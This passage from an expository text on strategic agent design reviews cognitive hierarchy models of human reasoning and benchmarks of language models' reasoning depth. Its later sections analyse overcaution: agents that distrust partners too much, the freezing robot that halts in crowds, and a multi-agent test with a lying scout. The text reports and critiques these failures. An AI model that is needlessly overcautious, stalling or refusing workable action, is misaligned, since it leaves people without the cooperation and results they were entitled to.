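Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately in 24 sets of guessing-game data to see whether one average could work for many games. The estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30 (the paper's introduction mistakenly calls 1.61 the median). In 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55, and half of the estimates were between 0.98 and 2.21.

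The hierarchy fitted better than Nash equilibrium in all five collections of these other games. In one typical game, for example, the row player had an action that paid more than any alternative whatever the column player did, and 92% of row players chose it. Column players could see that this action was best for the row player, yet 36% of them chose a poor reply to it. Equilibrium predicts that none would. The hierarchy predicts 45%, because a level-1 column player expects the row player to choose at random. An agent should therefore not assume that people will anticipate its action merely because it is obviously good for the agent.

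Estimates of τ from the guessing game varied widely between groups, from 1.0 for chief executives and 1.1 for 80-year-olds to 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Some of these groups were small (20 chief executives took part), so the exact ranking means little. Still, the winning number would have been about 25 among the chief executives and 13 among the game theorists, so an agent that used one group's estimate to play against the other would have guessed badly.

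The model also fails clearly in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many people chose the equilibrium action although no number of steps in the hierarchy leads to it. The best-fitting τ for those games was 0, which would mean that everyone chose at random. Camerer and colleagues excluded the three games when they estimated a common τ for that collection, because including them would have reduced the estimate to 0 as well.

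### Whether a person has a level

The evidence mostly suggests that a designer can't measure a person's depth of reasoning once and use it everywhere. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, recount that Stahl and Wilson found a stable depth in 72% of their players, but all of their games belonged to one family. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) compared guessing games with a different family and found that people's levels carried over only to a limited extent. Another group of researchers found a correlation of just 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in the guessing game.

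One possible reason is that a person's choice reflects what they believe about their opponents as well as how far they can reason. Someone who can follow the reasoning all the way to 0 should still guess about 25 against players like those in Nagel's experiment. The level of reasoning observed in a person's choice is therefore only a lower bound on how far they can reason.

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the effect of beliefs by telling people that their opponents were perfectly rational computer players. People reasoned further against the computers than against human choices, and 38% showed the same level in ring games and guessing games, 6 percentage points more than expected if the two levels were unrelated. Against human choices, the levels matched no more often than chance. They conclude that strategic ability may be a lasting trait. That may be right, but 6 points is a small difference,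 and most people changed level between games even with their beliefs held fixed.

Beliefs about the opponent change how people play. In experiments published in 2016, Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta told players either whether their opponent studied humanities or mathematics and science, or whether the opponent had a high or low score on a test, and the players adjusted their choices. Alaoui and Penta propose that people think one step further when the step seems worth the effort, so higher stakes should make them reason more deeply. Camerer and colleagues report some support for this. In one guessing game, τ roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4, though only 14 people played for the higher prize.

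Ability also limits how deeply people reason. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, each person played both sides of a two-person guessing game and collected both payoffs. No one could be wrong about an opponent, but 69% still did not find the best pair of guesses. In another, about half of the people at intermediate levels had reached the limit of their ability, while the rest could have reasoned more deeply if they had expected others to do so. The same choice can therefore come from people who differ in whether they can reason more deeply against a stronger opponent.

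What people see of each other may also distort these beliefs. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) models players who mostly see others close to their own depth, as on a leaderboard that shows only nearby ranks. The weight on each lower level is multiplied by a parameter *p* for every step below the player's own level. With *p* = 1 the model is the ordinary cognitive hierarchy, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes level-k. With *p* = 0.5 and τ = 1.5, the level-2 player from the earlier example puts weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on levels 0 and 1, and guesses 25 instead of 26.7. In this model, the deepest reasoners can end up doing worse than moderate ones, because they overestimate the other players' depth the most. So far the support comes from theory and simulation, but it is a reason for designers to ask which other players a person has been watching.

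### The choice of level 0

Every prediction in these models depends on an assumption about what level-0 players do. In some games, that assumption determines the predicted choice at every higher level, so a designer who measured people's depth of reasoning perfectly would still not know what they will choose. In the joint-project game, suppose level-0 players choose at random and so join half the time. Joining then gives a level-1 player an average payoff of 2, less than the 3 for staying out, so players at level 1 and above all stay out. If level-0 players instead go for the largest payoff they can see, which is the 4 for joining, everyone at the higher levels joins too.

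Researchers can also overestimate how deeply people reason if they assume the wrong starting point. Arad and Rubinstein describe a hide-and-seek game in which a level-k analysis, based on its own assumption about level 0, placed many players at levels 3 and 4. In a later study, the arguments players gave showed no common starting point, and few players went more than two steps from wherever they began.

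The 11–20 game mostly avoids this problem, because 19 is the best response both to a player who asks for 20 and to one who chooses at random. Ring games avoid it by design, because they show how people react to a change in the fourth player's payoffs, and this requires no theory of what an unreasoning (level-0) player does. Most real situations have neither advantage, so a designer has to estimate level-0 behaviour and depth together.

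In 2019, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown modelled level-0 players using simple rules, such as choosing the action with the best possible payoff, the best guaranteed payoff or the fairest outcome. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) report in *ElementaryNet* that these richer level-0 models substantially improved predictions.

### Adding errors and learning from data

So far, every player above level 0 always takes the best action. *Quantal cognitive hierarchy* replaces this with the logit rule from the previous section. A level-*k* player chooses action *a* with probability

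P(*a*) = exp[λ × *u*(*a*)] / Σ exp[λ × *u*(*b*)],

where *u*(*a*) is the average payoff of *a* against the lower levels, λ is the precision, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. Each level also allows for the errors of those below it.

These errors can change a forecast considerably. In the joint-project game with a random level 0 and τ = 1.5, the model without errors predicts that 11% of people will join, all of them level-0 players. With a precision of 1, level-1 players join 27% of the time and level-2 players 17%, which raises the forecast for the whole population to 27%. That is still far below the three quarters at which joining becomes worthwhile for the agent, but an agent that had ruled out joining above level 0 would see far more people join than it predicted.

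Camerer and colleagues left errors out of their model because including them improved the fit only a little in most of their games. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) later pooled ten sets of experimental data and scored models on choices that had not been used to fit them. A level-k model with quantal errors beat the ordinary level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, as well as quantal response equilibrium, which has errors but no levels. A simpler quantal cognitive hierarchy model did better still. For an agent that must predict new choices, this comparison matters more than the fit to old ones, and it favours including errors.

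Neural networks have since improved on these hand-built models. GameNet, introduced in 2016, learns its level-0 behaviour from data and then applies several rounds of strategic reasoning to it. d'Eon and colleagues proved that GameNet's level-0 part can itself reason strategically, so the levels above it no longer show how many steps of reasoning people take.

Their network, ElementaryNet, prevents this by compressing both players' payoffs in each outcome into a single number before any complex processing. Too little information remains for it to predict the other player's choice and respond to it. The researchers trained both networks on 26,553 human choices in 366 games from 12 studies. ElementaryNet alone predicted worse than a quantal cognitive hierarchy with only two parameters. With one level of quantal reasoning added, it matched GameNet and beat the hand-built models. Adding a second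 or third level made its predictions worse, possibly because the network then fitted quirks of the training data.

The comparison shows that a good predictor of these choices must include some strategic reasoning, and that a better model of level 0 can make extra levels unnecessary. It does not show that people take only one step, because the learned level 0 is much richer than random choice and may account for behaviour that a simpler model would attribute to level 2.

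*General Social Agents* (2025) tries another way of making predictions. It gives strategic AI agents instructions grounded in theories of behaviour and tests them against human choices in new games. On average, the agents' predictions made each observed choice 1.48 times as likely as the cognitive hierarchy did. The factor was 1.38 against a standard method of selecting an equilibrium, so the hierarchy did slightly worse than that method in these games. Even a model that has predicted well in dozens of experiments can do poorly in new games.

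### What a designer may assume

A quantal cognitive hierarchy with τ near 1.5, which puts most players at levels 0 to 2, is a reasonable starting point for an unfamiliar group of people facing a new game. The designer should then re-estimate τ, the precision and level-0 behaviour from choices in the actual setting, because all three can change with the people, the stakes and the way the game is presented. Estimating τ takes only a moderate amount of data. In Camerer and colleagues' guessing games, samples of 50 or more people usually narrowed it to a range about 1 wide. That is enough to tell groups like the game theorists and the chief executives apart, but not to distinguish a τ of 1.3 from one of 1.6.

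The agent can treat each level as a type, as in the earlier sections, and update its probabilities as it watches a particular person. This may work well within one kind of game. When the game, the stakes or the apparent opponent changes, the agent should return to the distribution for the group, since the person's earlier level is a poor predictor of their next one. It should be especially careful with someone whose reasoning has seemed shallow. A person who stopped at level 1 when little was at stake may have been able to go further, and a plan that depends on their shallow reasoning gives them a reason to do so.

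## Estimating how deeply language models reason

Language models have no well-tested distribution of reasoning levels like the one for people, so a designer who expects a system to face them lacks that starting point. Part of the difficulty is that "depth" can mean three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. It can mean how many steps a model can work through when it knows its opponent's level, how many it takes when nobody mentions levels, or how many it expects others to take.

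### Games that give each level its own action

A player's action reveals its level only if every level acts differently. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) calls this property *level-k distinguishability* and shows that a bargaining game from earlier research lacks it. In the game, two players each claim part of a pool of items and receive their claims only if the pool can cover both. Suppose there are ten identical items and a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about the other player, claims seven. A level-1 player expects this and claims the remaining three. A level-2 player expects a claim of three and claims seven, so a claim of seven could come from either a level-0 or a level-2 player.

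Zhang and Sarkar avoid this with a new game for five players in a ring, based on the 11–20 game from the previous section. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount. A player whose number is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's gets 10 more, and one whose number is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's gets 3 more. Level-0 players pick 20. A level-1 player expects both neighbours to do so and picks 17, which pays 27. Level 2 picks 14 and level 3 picks 11. Against neighbours at 11, going down to 8 would pay 18 and retreating to 20 would pay 20, but 18 pays 21, so level 4 jumps up. The choices for levels 0 to 9 are

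20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

and level 10 returns to 20. A model that merely kept subtracting 3 would reach 8 at level 4 and give itself away.

The other three games in the test are a modified 11–20 game with numbers from 50 to 70, an auction in which both bidders pay their bids, and a game in which two players each demand a share of 20. These games also separate the levels of reasoning, but the choices mostly change by a constant step from one level to the next, so a model could extrapolate from the first two levels without doing the reasoning.

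### Knowing the level and inferring it

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so a correct answer took one to ten steps. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions and had to infer the level. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the level described and then with the level inferred.

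| Model | Modified 11–20 | Auction | Demand game | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When they knew the opponent's level, three of the four models were right in most trials, at depths that few people in any experiment have approached. Sonnet was right only about half the time, but it was within one level of the answer in at least 91% of trials in every game. Its individual steps were correct, but it stopped one step early when the task needed more than four. The prompts also switch at that point from describing the opponent in words to giving a level number, so Sonnet may have misread the number rather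 than reached the limit of how deeply it can reason.

When the models had to infer the opponent's level, accuracy collapsed in the auction and the demand game. Much of this collapse comes from the scoring. The simulated opponents made errors, following the quantal response rule, but the test accepts only the best reply to an opponent who makes none. A model that sensibly allowed for a level-1 opponent's errors would therefore have been marked wrong in both games. By the paper's formulas, a level-1 opponent in the demand game demands 19 only about 41% of the time and often asks for less. Against this opponent, the accepted answer of 18 earns about 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns about 10.5. In the auction, the accepted bid against a level-1 opponent is 2, although 3 earns more.

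In the modified 11–20 game, where opponents stray less from their intended number, the models scored between 80% and 91%. More than half of their misses came at the deepest level, where the test counted 50 as correct but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Given the opponent's errors, 70 earns slightly more. These models could evidently infer a level from a clear record. Accuracy was lower when the opponents acted more randomly, but such records also contain less information about the level.

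### Depth without prompting

In ordinary use, a language model isn't told its opponent's level, and estimates of how deeply models then reason range from almost nothing to nearly four steps. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to the choices of six language models in 15 small matrix games. Their average levels ranged from 0.4 to 1.2, somewhat below the 1.5 typical of people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* likewise places its agents between levels 0 and 1 in guessing games. But Zhang and Sarkar report that *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models trained for reasoning took about three steps in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games, compared with fewer than two for people.

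The set-up accounts for some of this spread. In CHBench, Qwen-max had an average level of 0.44 when the prompt contained only the rules, 0.20 after it discussed the game with another copy of itself, and 1.23 when the prompt included the earlier rounds. Including the earlier rounds raised the estimate for all six models. Some of the games also fail the distinguishability test. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, players at every level above 0 defect, so that game cannot distinguish a level-1 player from a level-4 player.

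A model's guess can also suggest deeper reasoning than its written reasoning shows. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had models play a two-player game in which the guess closer to two thirds of the average wins, and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. GPT-4o's average guess was 11.2, which corresponds to level 3.69, but its written reasoning contained only 2.27 nested steps on average. The lower guess always wins this game because it is always closer to two thirds of the average, so a player who picks 0 cannot lose. Seeing this requires no theory of the opponent, yet none of the models picked 0, compared with about 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals in the human experiment.

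Repeated games show whether a model revises its play as it learns about the other players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a ten-round *public goods game*. Four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common pot, and each player receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. People start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back by 0.91 tokens per round. At every model size, average contributions stayed flat or rose slightly. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost always gave its usual amount even when the prompt included notice of the last round.

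Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level that its training has linked to that kind of game, and then keeps to it. The evidence that models keep to one level is good, at least for the models tested. The evidence about which level they use is weaker, because keeping every token earns a player the most whatever the others do. A player at any level above 0 should therefore contribute nothing, so a steady contribution may reflect a learned habit of cooperating rather than a level of reasoning. The Qwen 2.5 models are also old and fairly small, and Teo notes that larger models in another study did defect in the last round.

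### Famous games and memory

The two-thirds guessing game appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recall an answer instead of working one out. Teo's largest model guessed 44.44 at every sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness). This number is the upper limit after two rounds of the elimination argument, and explanations of the game usually include it, but it is a poor guess against most opponents.

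*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) used the 11–20 game because models were less likely to have memorised it. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) recount in *Strategizing with AI* that models that seem more sophisticated than people in the guessing game looked less sophisticated in the 11–20 game. Memorisation would explain the difference, although people's reasoning levels also change from one game to another.

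Changing the payoffs of a known game is a more direct check of whether models reason or remember. Zhang and Sarkar describe work by Nie and colleagues in which performance dropped sharply when random payoff tables replaced named games, and work by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the standard strategy after new payoffs had moved the equilibrium. By contrast, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, because they face situations no earlier tournament contained and because different models play in very different styles. The new situations are some evidence of reasoning, but the different styles are weaker evidence, since models with different training could also remember different things.

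The strongest recent models clearly do more than recall. *GENSTRAT* (2026) generated 50 new games and solved 27 exactly. GPT-6 Astra lost nothing relative to equilibrium play in 99.1% of its decisions. Weaker models did so in 89% of decisions on the easiest third of the games and 69% on the hardest, though only two of the hardest games could be scored. But equilibrium play doesn't require a model of the opponent, and *GENSTRAT* finds that reasoning about the opponent does not yet improve results in single-deal games.

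### What models expect of others

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using nearly 10,000 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what people had done.

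People seem to make the same mistake about one another. In a second experiment, models inferred what somebody wanted from that person's choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. People could therefore think a model understands them very well even if it predicts them badly. However, gambles involve no opponent, so the experiment with gambles shows that the models overrated people's rationality but not that they overrated people's depth of reasoning.

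The guessing game comes closer to measuring expectations about depth. Alekseenko and colleagues described the opponents from 16 earlier human experiments to five models and collected 50 guesses from each model for each experiment. The models mostly guessed lower than the people had, and the researchers conclude that models expect more sophisticated competitors than people do. But a player who wants to win should guess lower than the average. The table compares the models' guesses with the guess that would have won in three games with 18 players and a target of two thirds of the average.

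| Opponents | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

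All five models guessed too low against the first group, but four of them guessed too high against the second. Only Llama consistently expected too much of its opponents. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely adjusted to the audience of experts, so they erred more from insensitivity to the opponent than from overestimating people. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so some models may have been imitating the group instead of trying to beat it. Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms also changed the results, raising GPT-4o mini's average guess against the first group from 22.2 to 33.5.

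Many language models play as if other AIs reason more deeply than humans. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play the "guess two-thirds of the average" game against humans, against other AI models and against "AI models like you". The guesses of 21 models clearly depended on the opponent, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Kim calls this self-awareness, but a learned association between AI and rationality would produce the same guesses.

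A guess of 20 is reasonable against people like Nagel's players. The guess of 0 was a mistake against the AIs Kim tested, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which typically guessed 50, and Claude 3 Haiku, which typically guessed 33. If all 28 models had played one another with the guesses they gave, the winning number would have been roughly 5 or 6. An AI agent that assumes every other AI agent is perfectly rational will misjudge the cheaper and older ones.

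These measurements of expectations come from models released up to 2025, and newer models may have more accurate expectations. *BehaviorBench* (2026) offers a suitable test, in which a model plays the two-thirds game against recorded guesses by real people. A model scores well on this test by reasoning to the depth that wins against those people, whereas it would score best in a comparison with the equilibrium by guessing 0.

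### From belief to action

An accurate estimate of the opponent helps only if the model acts on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to extract information about the opponent from the internal activity of three open language models. In four of five tasks, such as estimating how often an opponent plays each action or which poker card it holds, the probes were more accurate than the language model's own answers. Choosing the best action for the extracted estimate would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. Putting the estimate into the prompt did not consistently help.

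Zhang and Sarkar seem to find the opposite. When the level was described, their models' written expectations and final actions matched at almost every depth. The two results are compatible, because Zhang and Sarkar's models reasoned at length before answering, while the prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print for their matrix games allows only a single-letter answer. Zhang and Sarkar also excluded trials whose reasoning was too unclear to assign a level, which probably makes the agreement look better than it is. A designer should therefore let the model reason before it acts, and judge it by its actions as well as its explanation.

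### Choosing the right depth for the partner

Deeper reasoning does not always produce better results. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. The human entrants beat the language models, mostly with allocations of intermediate sophistication. Players gained an advantage by reasoning to the depth that suited the field of opponents, but those who reasoned less or more deeply than that did not clearly do better than players with a primitive strategy.

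Agents that want the same thing can still fail to cooperate if their depths of reasoning are incompatible. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents that reason at a fixed level and had pairs of them choose between two options for 15 rounds. Each agent earned 5 points in a round if they chose differently and nothing if they chose alike. Pairs one level apart earned the full 75 points. Two level-1 agents earned 0, because each expected the other to make the same naive choice and both switched away from it. In a simulated kitchen, pairs one level apart finished a soup in 44 to 51 steps on average, while other pairs needed at least 83 and often failed.

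Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level during play. The agent simulates partners at levels 0, 1 and 2, tracks how often each one correctly predicts the real partner's action, and responds to the action predicted by one with a good record. This worked across their coordination tasks. The agent uses the method of types from the first section, with levels as the types, so it can also fail when its partner fits none of them.

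A designer who uses a language model as an agent should therefore test separately how deeply it can reason and how deeply it chooses to reason. A model that can handle ten steps when it knows the opponent's level may still take three steps against a partner who takes none. The second test should use the partners the agent will actually meet, including their errors, and measure the payoff it earns. Repeating that test with reworded prompts and different payoffs will show whether the model's choice of depth is stable.

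Data on how people play one another may not be enough to predict how they will play against an AI agent. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people chose significantly lower numbers in the guessing game against language models than against other people. But in the Blotto tournaments, people hardly changed their strategies when the opponents were models. Whether people reason differently about an AI agent seems to depend on the game, so the designer has to measure their play with the agent present and its identity as visible as it will be in use.

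## Weighing the cost of being exploited against the cost of overcaution

Even an agent that has studied its partners carefully will sometimes misjudge one, and trusting a partner wrongly rarely does the same harm as distrusting one wrongly. In the joint-project game, an agent that joins alone loses 3, while one that stays out when its partner joins loses only 1. Joining is therefore the better choice only when the partner is more than three times as likely to join as to stay out, which gives the threshold of 3/4 found earlier.

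The same reasoning works for any pair of costs. Let *E* be the loss from cooperating with a partner who does not (being exploited), and *C* the loss from holding back when the partner cooperates (overcaution). If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating pays more on average than holding back only if

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *E*, or equivalently *p* > *E* / (*E* + *C*).

Suppose staying out of the joint project yields 1 instead of 3. Joining wrongly now loses 1 and staying out wrongly loses 3, so the threshold falls to 1/4. An agent that kept its old threshold would stay out with a partner who joins 70% of the time, and would lose 4 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.8 per round on average.

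A wrong estimate of *p* does harm only if the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the original game, an agent that estimates 80% when the truth is 70% joins and gets 2.8 on average, only 0.2 less than it would get by staying out. The average loss from a wrong estimate is never more than the error in *p* multiplied by *E* + *C*, so a small error can cause a large loss only when *E* + *C* is large.

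### What moves the threshold

Repetition lowers the threshold if the agent can learn from its first attempt. Suppose the partner either always joins or never does, and ten rounds remain. An agent that joins and finds itself alone can stay out from then on, so it loses 3 once. An agent that never joins loses 1 in each of the ten rounds if its partner always joins. The threshold is then 3/13, or about 23%. If the agent had to make one choice for all ten rounds, both losses would be ten times as large and the threshold would return to 3/4.

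Irreversible harm raises the confidence an agent needs before joining. Suppose the partner decides afresh each round, and an agent that joins alone is out of the game for good. With ten rounds left, the agent loses 3 now and at least 3 in each of the nine later rounds if it joins alone, while it still loses at most 1 by staying out for one round. It should therefore join only if it is at least 97% sure that its partner will too. Even if the partner joins 97% of the time, an agent that joins ten times in a row has about a one in four chance of ending up out of the game.

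The calculation so far includes only the agent's own losses. When the agent wrongly stays out, its partner gets 0 instead of 4. An agent that cares equally about both payoffs should therefore count the loss from overcaution as 5, which lowers the threshold to 3/8. Harm to bystanders can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which mistake hurts them.

| Situation | Loss from joining wrongly | Loss from staying out wrongly | Join if *p* is above |
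|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Staying out pays 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Ten rounds, partner always or never joins | 3 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Ten rounds, joining alone is ruinous | at least 30 | 1 | at least 0.97 |
| Partner's payoff counts equally | 3 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Joining alone costs bystanders 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.88 |

### Missed opportunity and risk

The threshold is only useful if the agent has a reasonable estimate of *p*. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that receives a prediction of its opponent's strategy and doesn't know how far to trust it. The paper measures the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have earned by best responding to the opponent's true strategy. The *missed opportunity* is the largest gap when the prediction is correct, and the *risk* is the largest gap when the prediction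 may be wrong by any amount.

Their first example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and the agent wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The agent best responds to its prediction with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin, which is the maximin strategy. If it correctly predicts that the opponent always plays heads, it earns λ on average instead of 1, so its missed opportunity is 1 − λ. If the opponent always plays tails instead, the agent earns −λ on average, so its risk is 1 + λ. Full trust (λ = 1) therefore has a missed opportunity of 0 and a risk of 2, while both are 1 under complete distrust (λ = 0). Distrust still carries a risk because risk is measured against what the agent could have earned by predicting correctly.

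No other strategy does better in this game. To earn at most 1 − λ less than the best response when it correctly predicts tails, the agent must play heads with probability at most (1 − λ)/2. If the opponent plays heads instead, the agent earns at most −λ, which is at least 1 + λ less than the best response would have earned. The proof assumes the agent has no information except its prediction. An agent that can check its prediction during play can limit its losses in another way.

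An agent can't choose λ from the line from (1, 1) to (0, 2) alone. If the agent knew that its prediction was right with probability *r*, and wrong in the worst way otherwise, its average payoff would be λ(2*r* − 1). It should then trust the prediction fully when *r* is above one half and ignore it when *r* is below. Partial trust makes sense mainly for an agent that has no reliable value for *r* and wants to limit its worst-case loss.

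For other games, Li and colleagues prove that mixing the best response with the maximin strategy in the same way gives

missed opportunity ≤ (1 − λ)(μ − ν),
risk ≤ (1 − λ)(μ − ν) + λμη,

where μ is the largest payoff in absolute size, ν is the least the agent could earn against an opponent whose strategy it knew, and η measures how far apart the possible opponents are (at most 2). They also prove that some games force a trade-off like the one in matching pennies, but this doesn't mean that every game does.

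The joint-project game is more forgiving. Here μ is 4, ν is 3 and η is 2, so the formula allows a risk of up to 1 + 7λ. The actual risk is the larger of 3λ and 1, because an agent that predicts a refusal stays out and may miss a gain of 1. An agent that joins a third of the time when it predicts that its partner will join therefore has the same risk as one that never joins, and its missed opportunity falls from 1 to 2/3. A little trust costs nothing by this measure. (Choosing the strategy with the lowest such risk is called minimax regret, which the next section covers.)

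Li and colleagues extend the trade-off to games played over time, in which the players' actions change the situation they face. The agent chooses the action that does best against a blend of the predicted opponent and the worst-case one. Their upper and lower bounds have the same form but very different sizes. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the upper bound on missed opportunity for an agent that ignores its prediction is more than 400 times the largest reward for a single step. Total payoffs can't differ by more than 20 times that reward, so the bound is uninformative for this agent. The theorem is good evidence that the trade-off persists over time, but a designer can't use it to set λ.

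### Trusting too much and too little

Language models are sometimes exploited and sometimes too cautious. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report. As the rate of lying increased, the routing accuracy of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62.

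In a second test, agents could fail by trusting too little. Four agents discussed a decision between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time, so the groups failed at sharing or using information rather than at judging it. Distrust may explain only some of these failures, because an agent may also have kept its decisive fact to itself or given up on it too soon.

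Anthropic argues that no general trust setting can fix both problems. A more sceptical agent would catch more lies, but it would also be quicker to dismiss a lone colleague who knows something the others don't. People avoid this by making trust depend on the circumstances. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. In both tests one source disagreed with the rest, so counting how many sources agreed wouldn't distinguish the liar from the informed colleague. A better clue is whether a report contradicts facts that other scouts can confirm, as the liar's did, or adds to what they know, as a hidden fact usually does.

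Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that an agent can reduce both errors by getting better at telling partners apart. In the joint-project game at *p* = 0.75, joining and staying out both have an average payoff of 3, so adjusting the threshold gains nothing. An agent that could find out its partner's choice first would average 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.75 per round for that information. The information is most valuable at the threshold and adds little when the agent is already nearly sure.

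### The freezing robot

Overcaution caused problems for robots that move among people long before it did for language models. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot's planning software classifies every path through a sufficiently complex crowd as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists.

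A typical planner predicts where each person will walk and then looks for a path that avoids all of them. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area in which each person might be, until these areas cover the floor. More accurate predictions help in a sparse crowd, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that the robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everybody would walk without it. If a row of people approaches shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. Real people would move aside, but the planner's model leaves out their reactions to the robot. The model is therefore misspecified, and more data about how people walk on their own would not fix it.

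Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, with 488 runs in which a robot tried to cross six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A human operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was avoiding the other, and the researchers counted that run as unsafe. The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, while a planner that expected people and the robot to make room for each other was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. Expecting too little cooperation therefore made the robot more dangerous as well as slower. Under the planner that ignored cooperation, the robot often moved slowly along the walls to avoid the crowd, but it could not steer precisely enough to do this safely.

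A third planner only moved straight ahead and slowed or stopped whenever a collision threatened. It was always safe by design, but it stopped making progress when crowd density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot in every run and probably influenced the crowd, but this applied to all the planners.

Assuming cooperation also has a downside when people don't cooperate. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) measured how much people and robots each did to avoid a collision at two sites. The robots did significantly more than the people at both, and at one site people on average did not cooperate even minimally. Prediction models that assumed cooperation performed little or no better than the others. The researchers suspect that people found it easier to ignore the smaller of the two robots.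 Diners likewise hardly noticed the cafeteria team's robot until the team gave it a human-sized body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

A designer can't settle in advance how cooperative people are, so it makes more sense for the robot to estimate this while it navigates. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) does so by inferring each pedestrian's cooperativeness and adjusting how far ahead the robot plans. It is unclear how well such methods will work in busier places. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't test densities beyond those the developers worked with.

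### Both errors on the road

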